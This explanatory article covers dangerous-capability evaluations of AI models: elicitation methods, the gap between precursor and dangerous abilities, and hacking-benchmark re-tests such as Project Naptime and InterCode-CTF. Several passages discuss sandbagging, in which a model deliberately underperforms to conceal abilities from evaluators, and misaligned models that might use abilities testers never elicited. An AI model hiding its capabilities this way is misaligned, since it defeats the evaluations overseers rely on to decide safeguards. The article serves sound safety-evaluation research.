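# How better elicitation can raise precursor and dangerous AI capabilities together and make evaluation results outdated

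## What capability evaluations measure and what counts as a precursor

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write, program and operate other software. Developers cannot tell from the training process alone what a finished model will be able to do, so they test it for the abilities that worry them most, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

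Developers also test for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones and so give warning. The results of both kinds of test depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and testers differ in how much of this work they do and how well they do it. If somebody later finds a better method, the same model can score higher without any change to its original training. The old result then understates what the model can do, and if the dangerous ability has risen along with its precursor, the warning may come too late.

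### From a threat to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual evaluation procedure into four steps. Evaluators describe a threat, meaning a way the model could do harm. They design proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act, and then try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer acts, for instance by holding back the release or by halting training until it has dealt with the risk.

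A criminal gang might want a model to break into company networks. Evaluators cannot test this on real companies, so they test the model on an imitation network. Failure there supports calling the model safe only if a model that fails at this proxy task would also fail at the real attack. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can always assume this, because there may be another way to cause the same harm without the skill they tested.

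Developers compare evaluation results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require further safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. A model reaches High for hacking if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explicitly classes a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If a score is mistakenly low, a developer may therefore release a model without the safeguards it needs.

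Evaluations often don't give a clear pass or fail. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that preliminary results for its then-upcoming model GPT-6 Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. Several developers had applied stronger safeguards for similar reasons in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers.

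### A score belongs to a model and a method

A scaffold is the program around a model that lets it plan, call tools, see results and try again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, used SWE-bench, a public set of harmless tasks that involve fixing faults in ordinary software, to measure how much scaffolds affect performance. It ran the strongest models of the day in a minimal scaffold and in the best scaffold that outside developers had built. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised average success by almost 40%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Even a newer model in the minimal scaffold did worse than the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold. The gap had shrunk by AISI's latest tests in 2025, perhaps because scaffolds had come to matter less or because the benchmark was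 running out of hard tasks.

Evaluators can change more than the scaffold. AISI lists elicitation methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, and the software task shows how the main ones work.

**Prompting** is the choice of words in the request. An evaluator can tell the model to reproduce the fault before editing anything, or to split the job into parts. Small mistakes also affect results. If the testing program cuts off the end of the instructions, the model fails because it never received the whole task.

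**Tools** let the model act. With a command line, for example, it can run a program, read the error message and fix the code, instead of writing a correction it can't test.

The **scaffold** lets a model work on a task in several steps instead of giving a single answer. It sends the model the task, then repeatedly carries out the action the model proposes and returns the result, until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. A more elaborate scaffold may keep notes during a long task or have several copies of the model criticise one another.

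**Repeated attempts** exploit the randomness in a model's output. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, that is about 89%. Evaluators report the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts as pass@k, which can be far above the average success rate. The gap depends on how successes are spread across tasks. A model that always solves one task in five and never solves the other four also averages 20%, but its pass@10 is still 20%. Repetition also helps more when success is easy to recognise. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden string, evaluators can confirm success by checking the string, but they can't check a set of laboratory instructions this way.

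The **token budget** is the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AISI has used limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens for hacking exercises and 100 million for simulated attacks on whole networks. An attempt that reaches the limit before the model finishes the task counts as a failure, even if the model might have succeeded with more tokens.

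**Fine-tuning** is further training on a specialised set of examples. It is the only one of these methods that changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Evaluators include it because anyone who steals or downloads the weights can fine-tune the model too. Evaluators can also use it to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, since refusals can look like inability.

Since each of these settings can change the score, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration. They audited thousands of academic papers. Among those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. The audit examined only reporting, so it doesn't show how many of the results would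 change under better settings.

### Why failure does not disprove an ability

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested with a poor method. If s(M, e) is the score of model M under elicitation method e, the model's full ability on the test is the maximum of s(M, e) over all possible methods. Evaluators try only a handful of methods, so their score is a lower bound on that ability. If they used method e and e′ is a better one, the elicitation gap is s(M, e′) − s(M, e). This gap can be measured only after someone finds e′, and nobody can list all the methods that are still to be found.

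Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was the best possible. OpenAI similarly regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate the ceiling, since it often has no access to fine-tuning, uses less computation than it could and does not always build a custom scaffold. The general judgement in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is also that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

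Barnett and Thiergart grant that, in principle, evaluators testing for misuse by people need not find the best possible elicitation method. They only need to do better than any attacker, and they may have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training. If they still can't elicit anything harmful, that is decent evidence that attackers can't either. But the advantage disappears when the weights are public or stolen, and Google warns that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing the risk. The argument also fails for a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to elicit.

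A model might even hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a mathematical study of evaluation, contains a theorem that a model with an ability can behave exactly like one without it. A safety argument based only on behaviour must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen models sandbag when instructed to, but had not caught one doing so unprompted during its tests.

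A model's success on a test is also limited evidence of its capability. In a multiple-choice test, a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates the score. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a model which answers 60% of a set of security questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but that real tasks do not come from a standard set. If the test was sound, success sets a lower bound on the model's capability only for the task it did.

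### Precursor and dangerous capabilities

The distinction is clearest in hacking, where the precursor is solving an isolated exercise and the dangerous capability is attacking a network unaided. AISI's April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, covers tests of both on an Anthropic model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated corporate network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI expects this to take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model averaged 16.

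Each exercise tests one skill, whereas the network attack requires dozens of skills in sequence across many machines, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. The imitation network was still an easy target, because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. This kind of test measures something closer to the dangerous capability than a CTF does, but it could also serve as a precursor test for attacks on well-defended targets.

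A similar distinction appears in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrow, well-defined challenges at least once. On CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%. The first figure counts any success over several tries and the second is an average, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between the two abilities.

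In biology, the precursor is the ability to answer difficult questions about experiments and laboratory techniques. The dangerous capability is giving practical help that makes a weapon feasible for someone who could not otherwise make one. OpenAI's High threshold describes it as giving people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Intermediate skills include planning an experiment and finding out why it went wrong. AISI found that models overtook biologists with doctorates on its open-ended questions at the start of 2024 and first produced workable laboratory plans late that year. Neither result amounts to making a weapon, but together they show that one step can follow another within a year.

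Definitions differ on how closely a precursor must be tied to the dangerous capability. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, break a dangerous capability into smaller components that serve as early warnings on the way to a "red line". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes these components as "but for" skills, without which the harmful action is impossible. AISI uses the word more loosely, for skills "upstream of hazardous capabilities". Under the strict definition, a model that lacks the precursor must also lack the dangerous capability, while under the loose one it only tends to. Even under the strict definition, a low score on a precursor evaluation doesn't prove that the dangerous capability is absent, because the score is only a lower bound on the precursor skill.

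### Judging a model and warning about the next one

An evaluation of an existing model tests whether it is dangerous now. Evaluators can work on the model directly and try another method if they doubt a result. Precursor tests are used to forecast what models that do not exist yet will be able to do. Barnett and Thiergart explain that the developer thinks through the threats from future models, picks abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, tests for those, and stops development or release when they appear until precautions are in place.

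Advance warning matters most when testing after training would be too late. A developer can decline to release a model that would help criminals, but a powerful model that works against its developer could do damage during training or internal use.

The forecast requires more assumptions than the judgement. The precursor must appear before the dangerous ability, testers must elicit it well enough to notice it, and the time between the two must be longer than the time between tests. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are plausible, for example that a model will learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but they find no method for establishing such an order in general.

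Google designs its "early warning evaluations" around this problem. It sets alert thresholds that a model is meant to reach before the dangerous level, and it may test more often if progress is shrinking the safety buffer between the two. It also tries to test each model with the scaffolding and computation that later systems built on it will probably use, which means forecasting progress in elicitation as well as in models.

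### Three reasons why a score rises

Much of the evidence on elicitation comes from comparing an old score with a newer, higher one. The score may have risen because the model is new, because evaluators used a new elicitation method on an old model, or because the test changed. Only the second case can show that the earlier evaluation under-elicited the model.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Because these are different models, the increase doesn't indicate what GPT-5 might have scored with a better scaffold. The same problem can arise with different versions of a model that share a name. Mythos Preview at first failed a second AISI network, which imitated an industrial site, after getting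 stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way in. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved at a different point in the model's development, which completed both networks. This doesn't prove that the first version had the ability all along.

To isolate elicitation, a re-test has to keep the model and the tasks fixed and change only the method. Suppose that a developer brings out model M₂ with method e₂, where the earlier result came from M₁ with e₁. The total rise splits into two parts:

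s(M₂, e₂) − s(M₁, e₁) = [s(M₁, e₂) − s(M₁, e₁)] + [s(M₂, e₂) − s(M₁, e₂)]

The first bracket is the gain from elicitation, and measuring it requires running the old model with the new method. Without that run, the two parts can't be separated. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this problem in their own illustration of how much each setting contributes, where the figure for the effect of scaffolding also includes a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fine-tuning makes the two parts even harder to separate because it produces new weights. A brief round of fine-tuning on an existing model counts as elicitation, but a long and expensive one is closer to making a new model, and there is no agreed line between them.

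Changes to the test can also raise a score. Its makers may swap in easier tasks or fix a grading program that had rejected correct answers, in which case the old score was too low for reasons unrelated to elicitation. A score can also rise because the answers leaked into the training data and a later model memorized them. Such leaks can be unintentional. Balloccu and colleagues' 2024 audit of 255 studies, as described by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that within a single year researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models they were testing.

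## The theoretical argument: one improvement can cross two thresholds

A precursor test gives warning only if the dangerous capability is still some way off when the precursor appears. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot rely on this safety buffer because abilities may not appear in a predictable order, and even a small breakthrough in elicitation could suddenly raise the precursor and the dangerous capability together. They give this last point one sentence and do not develop it. How serious the problem is depends on the size of the jump compared with the buffer, and on whether one method helps with both kinds of task.

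### Three scenarios and a third factor

In the scheme Barnett and Thiergart criticise, a developer tests a model, finds no precursor capabilities, and assumes it can safely scale up by some amount before testing again. The developer runs the next test before reaching that limit, so the ranges it assumes to be safe overlap.

A test can detect a precursor capability in time for the developer to add safeguards if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is wide enough. But if the gap is smaller than the developer expected, a model can gain both capabilities between one test and the next. Testing more often would solve this problem if the developer knew how often to test.

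The remaining scenario has no warning period, and the paper describes it in two ways. In the text, the precursor and the dangerous capability appear at the same time, but in the figure caption, the dangerous capability appears without the expected precursor. If both appear together, the next precursor test is still positive, and the developer learns of the problem late. The precursor test stays negative if the dangerous capability appears alone, so the developer continues to believe the model is safe. An elicitation method that improves both abilities leads to the version in the text. Testing more often with the old method can't restore the warning, because that method detects neither ability.

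Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a third factor could cause both the precursor ability and the dangerous one. Suppose a model has enough knowledge of software flaws to solve hacking exercises and to attack a network, but fails at both because it loses track of its work after a few commands. A scaffold that keeps notes for it could fix both failures at once. Correlation studies could show whether real abilities share such a factor, but testers can also look for shared obstacles in a single model.

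In *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes described how METR, the AI testing organisation she founded, evaluated an early version of GPT-4. The model had great difficulty using websites. Better browsing tools seemed likely to arrive soon, and the testers did not want this one weakness to make every task fail, so they had a person operate the browser on the model's instructions. When they patched one weakness, the model failed elsewhere, which suggested that no single obstacle was holding it back. METR could not fine-tune the model, so it could not check how much fine-tuning would have changed the results.

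### What an early warning takes for granted

*Declare and Justify*, the companion paper, lists the assumptions behind this kind of forecast, several of which are relevant to elicitation. One is that the dangerous capability strictly requires the precursor. Pistillo and Stix illustrate the idea with a bank robbery. Emptying a vault takes several smaller skills, and mapping them would show which are essential and how many steps remain.

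If a precursor is necessary for a dangerous capability, the scenario in the caption can't happen, but the two can still arrive at the same time. The precursor may be the last component the model lacks, so a scaffold that supplies it also completes the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart raise the related difficulty that a model partly competent at each component might learn the rest from material in its prompt while it works.

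Testers must also elicit the precursor adequately. Otherwise, an attacker with a better method could reach the dangerous capability before the developer's tests have even detected the precursor.

The companion paper next assumes that the precursor and the dangerous capability are far enough apart in training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dangerous capability appears at ten times the compute that the precursor does, and that the developer tests after every fourfold increase. At least one test will then fall inside the gap. But suppose somebody also writes a scaffold that improves the model as much as five times more training compute would, which researchers call a compute-equivalent gain of five. Combined with a fourfold increase in compute, the scaffold produces a twentyfold gain, so the model can cross the whole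 gap between tests.

To notice this, the developer would have to track every input that raises capability, including algorithms, data and post-training enhancements such as tools and fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that dangerous capabilities could arise while total training compute stays constant. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), developers already test models with strong scaffolds under their safety frameworks, but the timing of new tests depends largely on training events, such as a finished run or a jump in effective compute. Rewriting a scaffold between assessments can therefore extend what a system can do without prompting a new test. The paper's main concern is scaffolds that rewrite their own tools or how they divide up a task. In its mathematical model, the gain from a loop that only samples more attempts is bounded, while the gain from one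 that rewrites itself in this way is not.

### A numerical illustration

A simple model shows how large the jump has to be. Its numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real AI system. Let a be the ability that an elicitation method draws out of a model, and d the difficulty of a task. The chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Let the precursor task have difficulty 0 and the dangerous task difficulty 1.5.

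| Elicitation method | Ability | Success on precursor task | Success on dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | 38% | 12% |
| Modestly better | 0.5 | 62% | 27% |
| Much better | 1.7 | 85% | 55% |

Suppose the developer's alarm goes off at 50% on the precursor task, and a model counts as dangerous at 50% on the dangerous one. The buffer between the two thresholds is then 1.5 units of ability. The much better method adds 2.2 units, which takes the model past both thresholds. The modestly better one adds 1 unit, which sets off the alarm but leaves the model 1 unit below the danger threshold.

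A model that starts below the alarm threshold can cross both thresholds in one jump only if the jump is larger than the buffer between them. Training gains use up the same buffer. If ability can grow by r through training and by g through elicitation between consecutive tests, the developer can be sure of a warning only while r + g is less than the buffer of 1.5. An elicitation gain too small to cross the buffer alone can therefore leave the developer without a warning when it coincides with a new model.

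The formula gives the model a single ability for all tasks, so simultaneous improvement is built in. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve of the same shape to 1,324 scores from 179 models, with a separate slope for each benchmark. They acknowledge that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities and chose it mainly for simplicity. The curve predicted scores well on most benchmarks that had plenty of data, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

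Ho and colleagues also think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. For the same reason, a developer who used near-zero scores to estimate how far a model is from being able to do a dangerous task could overestimate the buffer.

### Why long tasks can improve abruptly

Many dangerous tasks consist of a long series of steps, which makes them especially sensitive to small gains in reliability. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the attempt, the model completes all t steps with probability p^t. Suppose a better scaffold raises p from 0.90 to 0.98. The model's success rate on a 30-step task then rises from about 4% to 55%, while its success rate on a 5-step precursor task rises from 59% to 90%.

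A developer watching only the exercise would see a good improvement but might not guess that the long task had gone from almost certain failure to a better than even chance of success. But the exercise success rate was already 59% under the old scaffold, so an alarm set at 50% would have gone off before the improvement. To cross 50% on both tasks at once, an improvement would have to cut the error rate per step from above 13% to below about 2.3%.

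*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If p is the accuracy per step, the length at which the model succeeds half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 7 steps at p = 0.90 and 34 at p = 0.98. The paper then tests real models on a task with very easy steps, in which they look up numbers in a supplied dictionary and keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

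Some of the remedies were changes in elicitation. Removing earlier turns from the model's context reduced the effect of past mistakes, and asking models to reason step by step greatly increased the number of additions they could carry out in one turn. But the task tests only execution, because the researchers supplied the plan and the information. A scaffold that makes a model more reliable won't help it with a step it doesn't know how to do.

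More realistic work gives the formula some support. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits METR's results on software and research tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under this assumption, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole attempt fail, and that the models were bad at recovering from mistakes. If a scaffold helped them recover, the formula would no longer hold, and the gain could be larger than it predicts. Ord does not know whether the pattern holds on other sets of tasks.

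In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts by ten models, some success rates were lower than the formula predicts and others were higher. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, although its score on short tasks implied 33%. But average success across the ten models was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, when independent errors would have made it fall further. The 55% in the illustration therefore doesn't predict how often a real 30-step attack would succeed, even if the reliability of each step were known.

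### Outdated results and lost warnings

Better elicitation can do harm by showing that a released model is more capable than its evaluation suggested, and by using up the time a developer expected to have before a dangerous capability arrived.

The first harm is that an evaluation result can become outdated. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that if a developer releases a model widely without much elicitation, a later technique may reveal that the model lacked sufficient safeguards. The developer can add safeguards to a model that it runs on its own computers, but not to copies that others have downloaded or stolen. A thief might take a model that has little protection because it seems harmless, then find a dangerous use for it two years later, when elicitation methods have improved.

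Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate the strength of evidence from an old result. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, this factor is one ninth, so a developer who began with even odds would estimate a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose a better method then shows that the old procedure would have caught only 30% of dangerous models. The factor becomes 0.78 and the estimate 44%, so the old test's failure to elicit harm, though genuine, is now weak evidence of safety.

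When a warning is lost, the developer loses months in which it meant to improve security or prepare safeguards. This can happen even if no released model has an outdated evaluation, as when a new method arrives together with a new model and the developer tests that model accurately. An evaluation result can also become outdated without a lost warning, for instance if the developer had already found the precursor and begun to prepare.

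*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) similarly distinguishes, in a mathematical model of testing, between underestimating how dangerous a system is and noticing late that it has crossed a threshold. In one simulation, a weak but consistent set of tests missed the crossing just under 10% of the time. When the tests became much less sensitive just above the threshold, this rose to 40%. Developers who concentrate on precursors and neglect harder tests therefore risk missing a danger that has already arrived. The simulation assumes that old test results persist as AI advances, an assumption that a new elicitation method could undermine.

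### When the argument fails

If an earlier test found the precursor and the developer then prepared as though the dangerous capability might follow at any time, the developer loses little when better elicitation suddenly raises both. But this depends on the developer acting on the test result, and Barnett and Thiergart worry that after an alarm there will be strong commercial and political pressure to find quick and incomplete fixes, or to dismiss the result because the science of evaluation is young.

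The argument for simultaneous improvement also fails if the new method helps with only one skill. A tool for searching scientific papers might raise scores on biology questions, the precursor, without improving laboratory planning. The developer would then get its warning, perhaps earlier than necessary. If the method instead helped only with the dangerous task, precursor scores would not change. The two capabilities would again not rise together, but the developer would be worse off, in the situation the figure caption describes.

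Finally, there may be little left to elicit. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares prompts on a set of problems that recent models solve easily. On a sample of 100, an elaborate prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 88% to 97%, but GPT-5 scored 97% with or without it. A score that high leaves little room for improvement on the test, so the result doesn't prove that better elicitation would be useless on harder tasks. In any case, scores on a precursor test would have crossed the alarm threshold long before they came near the maximum.

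Experience with GPT-4 is a better reason to expect limited gains from better elicitation. Before the model's release, METR forecast how quickly the public would elicit abilities that METR's testers had missed. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that the public had found fewer than METR expected. The model's gains had been fairly large, but they had come mostly from OpenAI's continued training after release rather than from a sudden discovery about prompts. Barnes still saw no systematic way to rule out such a discovery. Barnett and Thiergart cite Project Naptime, a re-test of hacking ability, as a case in which a new scaffold dramatically improved performance.

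### Why misuse and misalignment differ

Barnett and Thiergart consider a lost warning more serious for misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, than for misuse by people, because testing after training can still prevent misuse but may come too late for a misaligned model. This difference is clearest when the jump occurs before release. If somebody discovers the better method after release, people can misuse the model with it immediately, and the earlier evaluation no longer protects against misuse. To prevent misuse, developers therefore have to anticipate the methods that attackers will use for as long as the model is available.

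*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which bases the resources for elicitation on those the relevant attackers would have. It scores the policy 75% on this criterion and recommends more detail about those resources, including the compute for fine-tuning. Without that detail, outsiders can't judge how much future improvement in elicitation the test allows for.

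For autonomous models, it isn't enough for evaluators to match the elicitation effort of human attackers. Barnes told Filan that evaluations stop giving much assurance once models can improve themselves, or can use far more resources than the evaluators did to try out scaffolds and elicit their own abilities. A model with billions of dollars and many copies of itself could repeat the evaluators' search for dangerous abilities on a much larger scale.

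Deliberate underperformance makes the problem worse. Fine-tuning might force a model to show an ability if people can write training examples of it, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write examples of an attack that humans have not yet discovered. *What Lies Beyond Perception* also shows that if a model can draw every distinction its evaluators can, eliciting harder does not improve their ability to detect concealment, although changing the evaluator can.

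### What precursor tests can still do

A precursor test can still be useful. Barnes argued in the interview with Filan that an alarm is valuable even if it goes off only when the dangerous capability has arrived, because the worst consequences need not follow at once and developers can still act. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can mark the latest point at which developers must act, but they object to waiting for that point. They recommend setting red lines much lower than would be necessary if evaluations were reliable. If a model crosses one, they recommend halting development until the developer has a principled case for safety.

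*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* is more optimistic about precursors. It proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of precursors that are causally connected to dangerous capabilities, and update it as knowledge improves. Developers could then treat these precursors as "penultimate redlines". The causal connection makes a positive result more meaningful, because the model has gained something the dangerous task requires, but the result doesn't show how much time remains before the model can do that task.

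*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when an ability will appear in small models. The precursor is a circuit, a part of the network that performs a particular function, and the method combines a signal from this circuit with the model's performance on a graded test. The target ability appeared 1.11 to 1.36 times as far into training as the combined signal. The paper does not claim that the method works for the most advanced models, and it tells developers to recalibrate after any change to the training recipe that could alter the timing. The interval also measures progress through training, so it does not cover a scaffold written after training.

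Barnes suggested building the buffer into the test to allow for later improvements in elicitation. Evaluators could give the model hints, divide the task into parts, or allow far more computation than users would normally pay for. If the model still fails with this help, elicitation methods probably need to improve more before it can succeed alone. If it succeeds, the developer learns which kind of help was enough and can prepare for a scaffold that provides it.

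## Re-tests of hacking ability after the first results were published

Project Naptime re-ran a benchmark that Meta had released two months earlier. Barnett and Thiergart cite it as an example of a dramatic gain from a new scaffold. Hacking ability is well suited to re-testing because success is easy to verify and outsiders can repeat a published test with a better method.

### Meta's exploitation tests and Project Naptime

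To track how well models exploit software flaws, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, wrote small programs, each with a flaw, and asked models for an input that would trigger it. They generated most of the programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. In the buffer-overflow tests, a program reserves a fixed stretch of memory, and the model must supply an input too long to fit, so that the excess changes a neighbouring value. The model gets half a point for overwriting the memory and a full point for setting the right value. The memory-corruption tests cover a wider range of flaws and award a point only for complete success.

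Most models scored zero on buffer overflows, and the top score was GPT-4 Turbo's 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models then available were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. They also wrote that reliably solving such tests would indicate a significant breakthrough.

Their prompt gave the model the whole source file and required a single answer in a fixed format, without any reasoning. The model couldn't run the program, so it couldn't notice and correct an answer that was nearly right. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this made the tasks unrealistically hard, since human researchers find flaws by forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it. Their scaffold, Naptime, let a model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run short scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit an answer for automatic checking.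 Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per task, which separates the effect of the scaffold from the effect of trying again. On the buffer-overflow tests they obtained these scores:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
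| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Repeating the original prompt could not have produced GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score. All the successes with that prompt were half-point answers, which a model could get by choosing an input of about the right length by chance. Glazunov and Brand expected the score with that prompt to level off near 0.50.

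The gain on memory corruption is smaller than it first appears. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with 20 Naptime attempts, but part of the rise came from a change to the test. Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that detects illegal uses of memory more consistently, and this alone raised the single-attempt score with the original prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. They then noticed that many of the programs had an easy, unintended solution, because one function crashed whenever it read an unexpected character. After they removed this flaw, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in 20 Naptime attempts and 0.32 in 20 attempts with the original prompt. Better elicitation therefore added 0.23 on the corrected test, compared with the rise of 0.60 in the headline figures. With one attempt each, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime than with the original prompt, at 0.22 against 0.27.

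GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime on buffer overflows. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to chain several tool calls to benefit, and that smaller models struggle to get every step right. They also found that Naptime's prompt, like Meta's before it, never mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw, so a re-test designed to correct poor elicitation had under-elicited the weaker models. Adding one sentence that explained the task raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, and Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in the same way.

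Meta's buffer-overflow result for GPT-4 Turbo thus became outdated in about two months without any change to the model. Meta's wider conclusion held up better. Glazunov and Brand called the work their models could do "admittedly rather basic" and thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to professionals. Every test program was certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research consists of deciding where to look. Both sets of tests measure precursor skills, so the results show that Naptime raised two precursors together, but not how much it would have helped with a real attack.

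Project Zero and Google DeepMind later developed Naptime into Big Sleep, and in October 2024 they reported the system's first discovery in real software, an exploitable memory flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite (Google Project Zero, 2024). The software developer Willison (2024) noted that Big Sleep was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 with Meta's prompt. This was not a clean re-test, because the scaffold kept changing and Google may have updated the model in the meantime. The system also had some help, because the team was looking for variants of flaws that people had already found. Still, within months the score of 0.01 had proved a badly misleading measure of what Gemini 1.5 Pro could contribute to finding flaws.

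### InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking exercises from a practice site for high-school students. Four published results seem to show rapid progress. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks in the original 2023 study, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 in March 2024. A scaffold called EnIGMA reached 72 of 100 that September, and the research group Palisade reached 81 of 85 in December.

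Readers took the Gemini figure as evidence about the model. Google's release report, *Gemini* (2023), had said that the most capable versions could solve entry-level challenges but that all versions struggled with longer exploration and planning. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) summarised DeepMind's tests as showing poor performance, with the largest Gemini model only slightly ahead of an open model on InterCode-CTF.

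The higher scores came from scaffolds. *EnIGMA* introduced tools that let a model operate interactive programs, such as a debugger or a connection to a remote server, which earlier scaffolds could not handle. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade instead prohibited interactive programs to keep things simple and relied on better prompts, ordinary command-line tools and repeated attempts.

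The four figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, tasks and numbers of attempts. Palisade removed 15 tasks, most of which depended on web pages that were no longer available. If EnIGMA failed all 15, its 72 successes amount to 85% of the remaining tasks, and Palisade's lead shrinks from 23 percentage points to 10. Palisade also counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and used o1-preview to plan and GPT-4o to carry out the plan.

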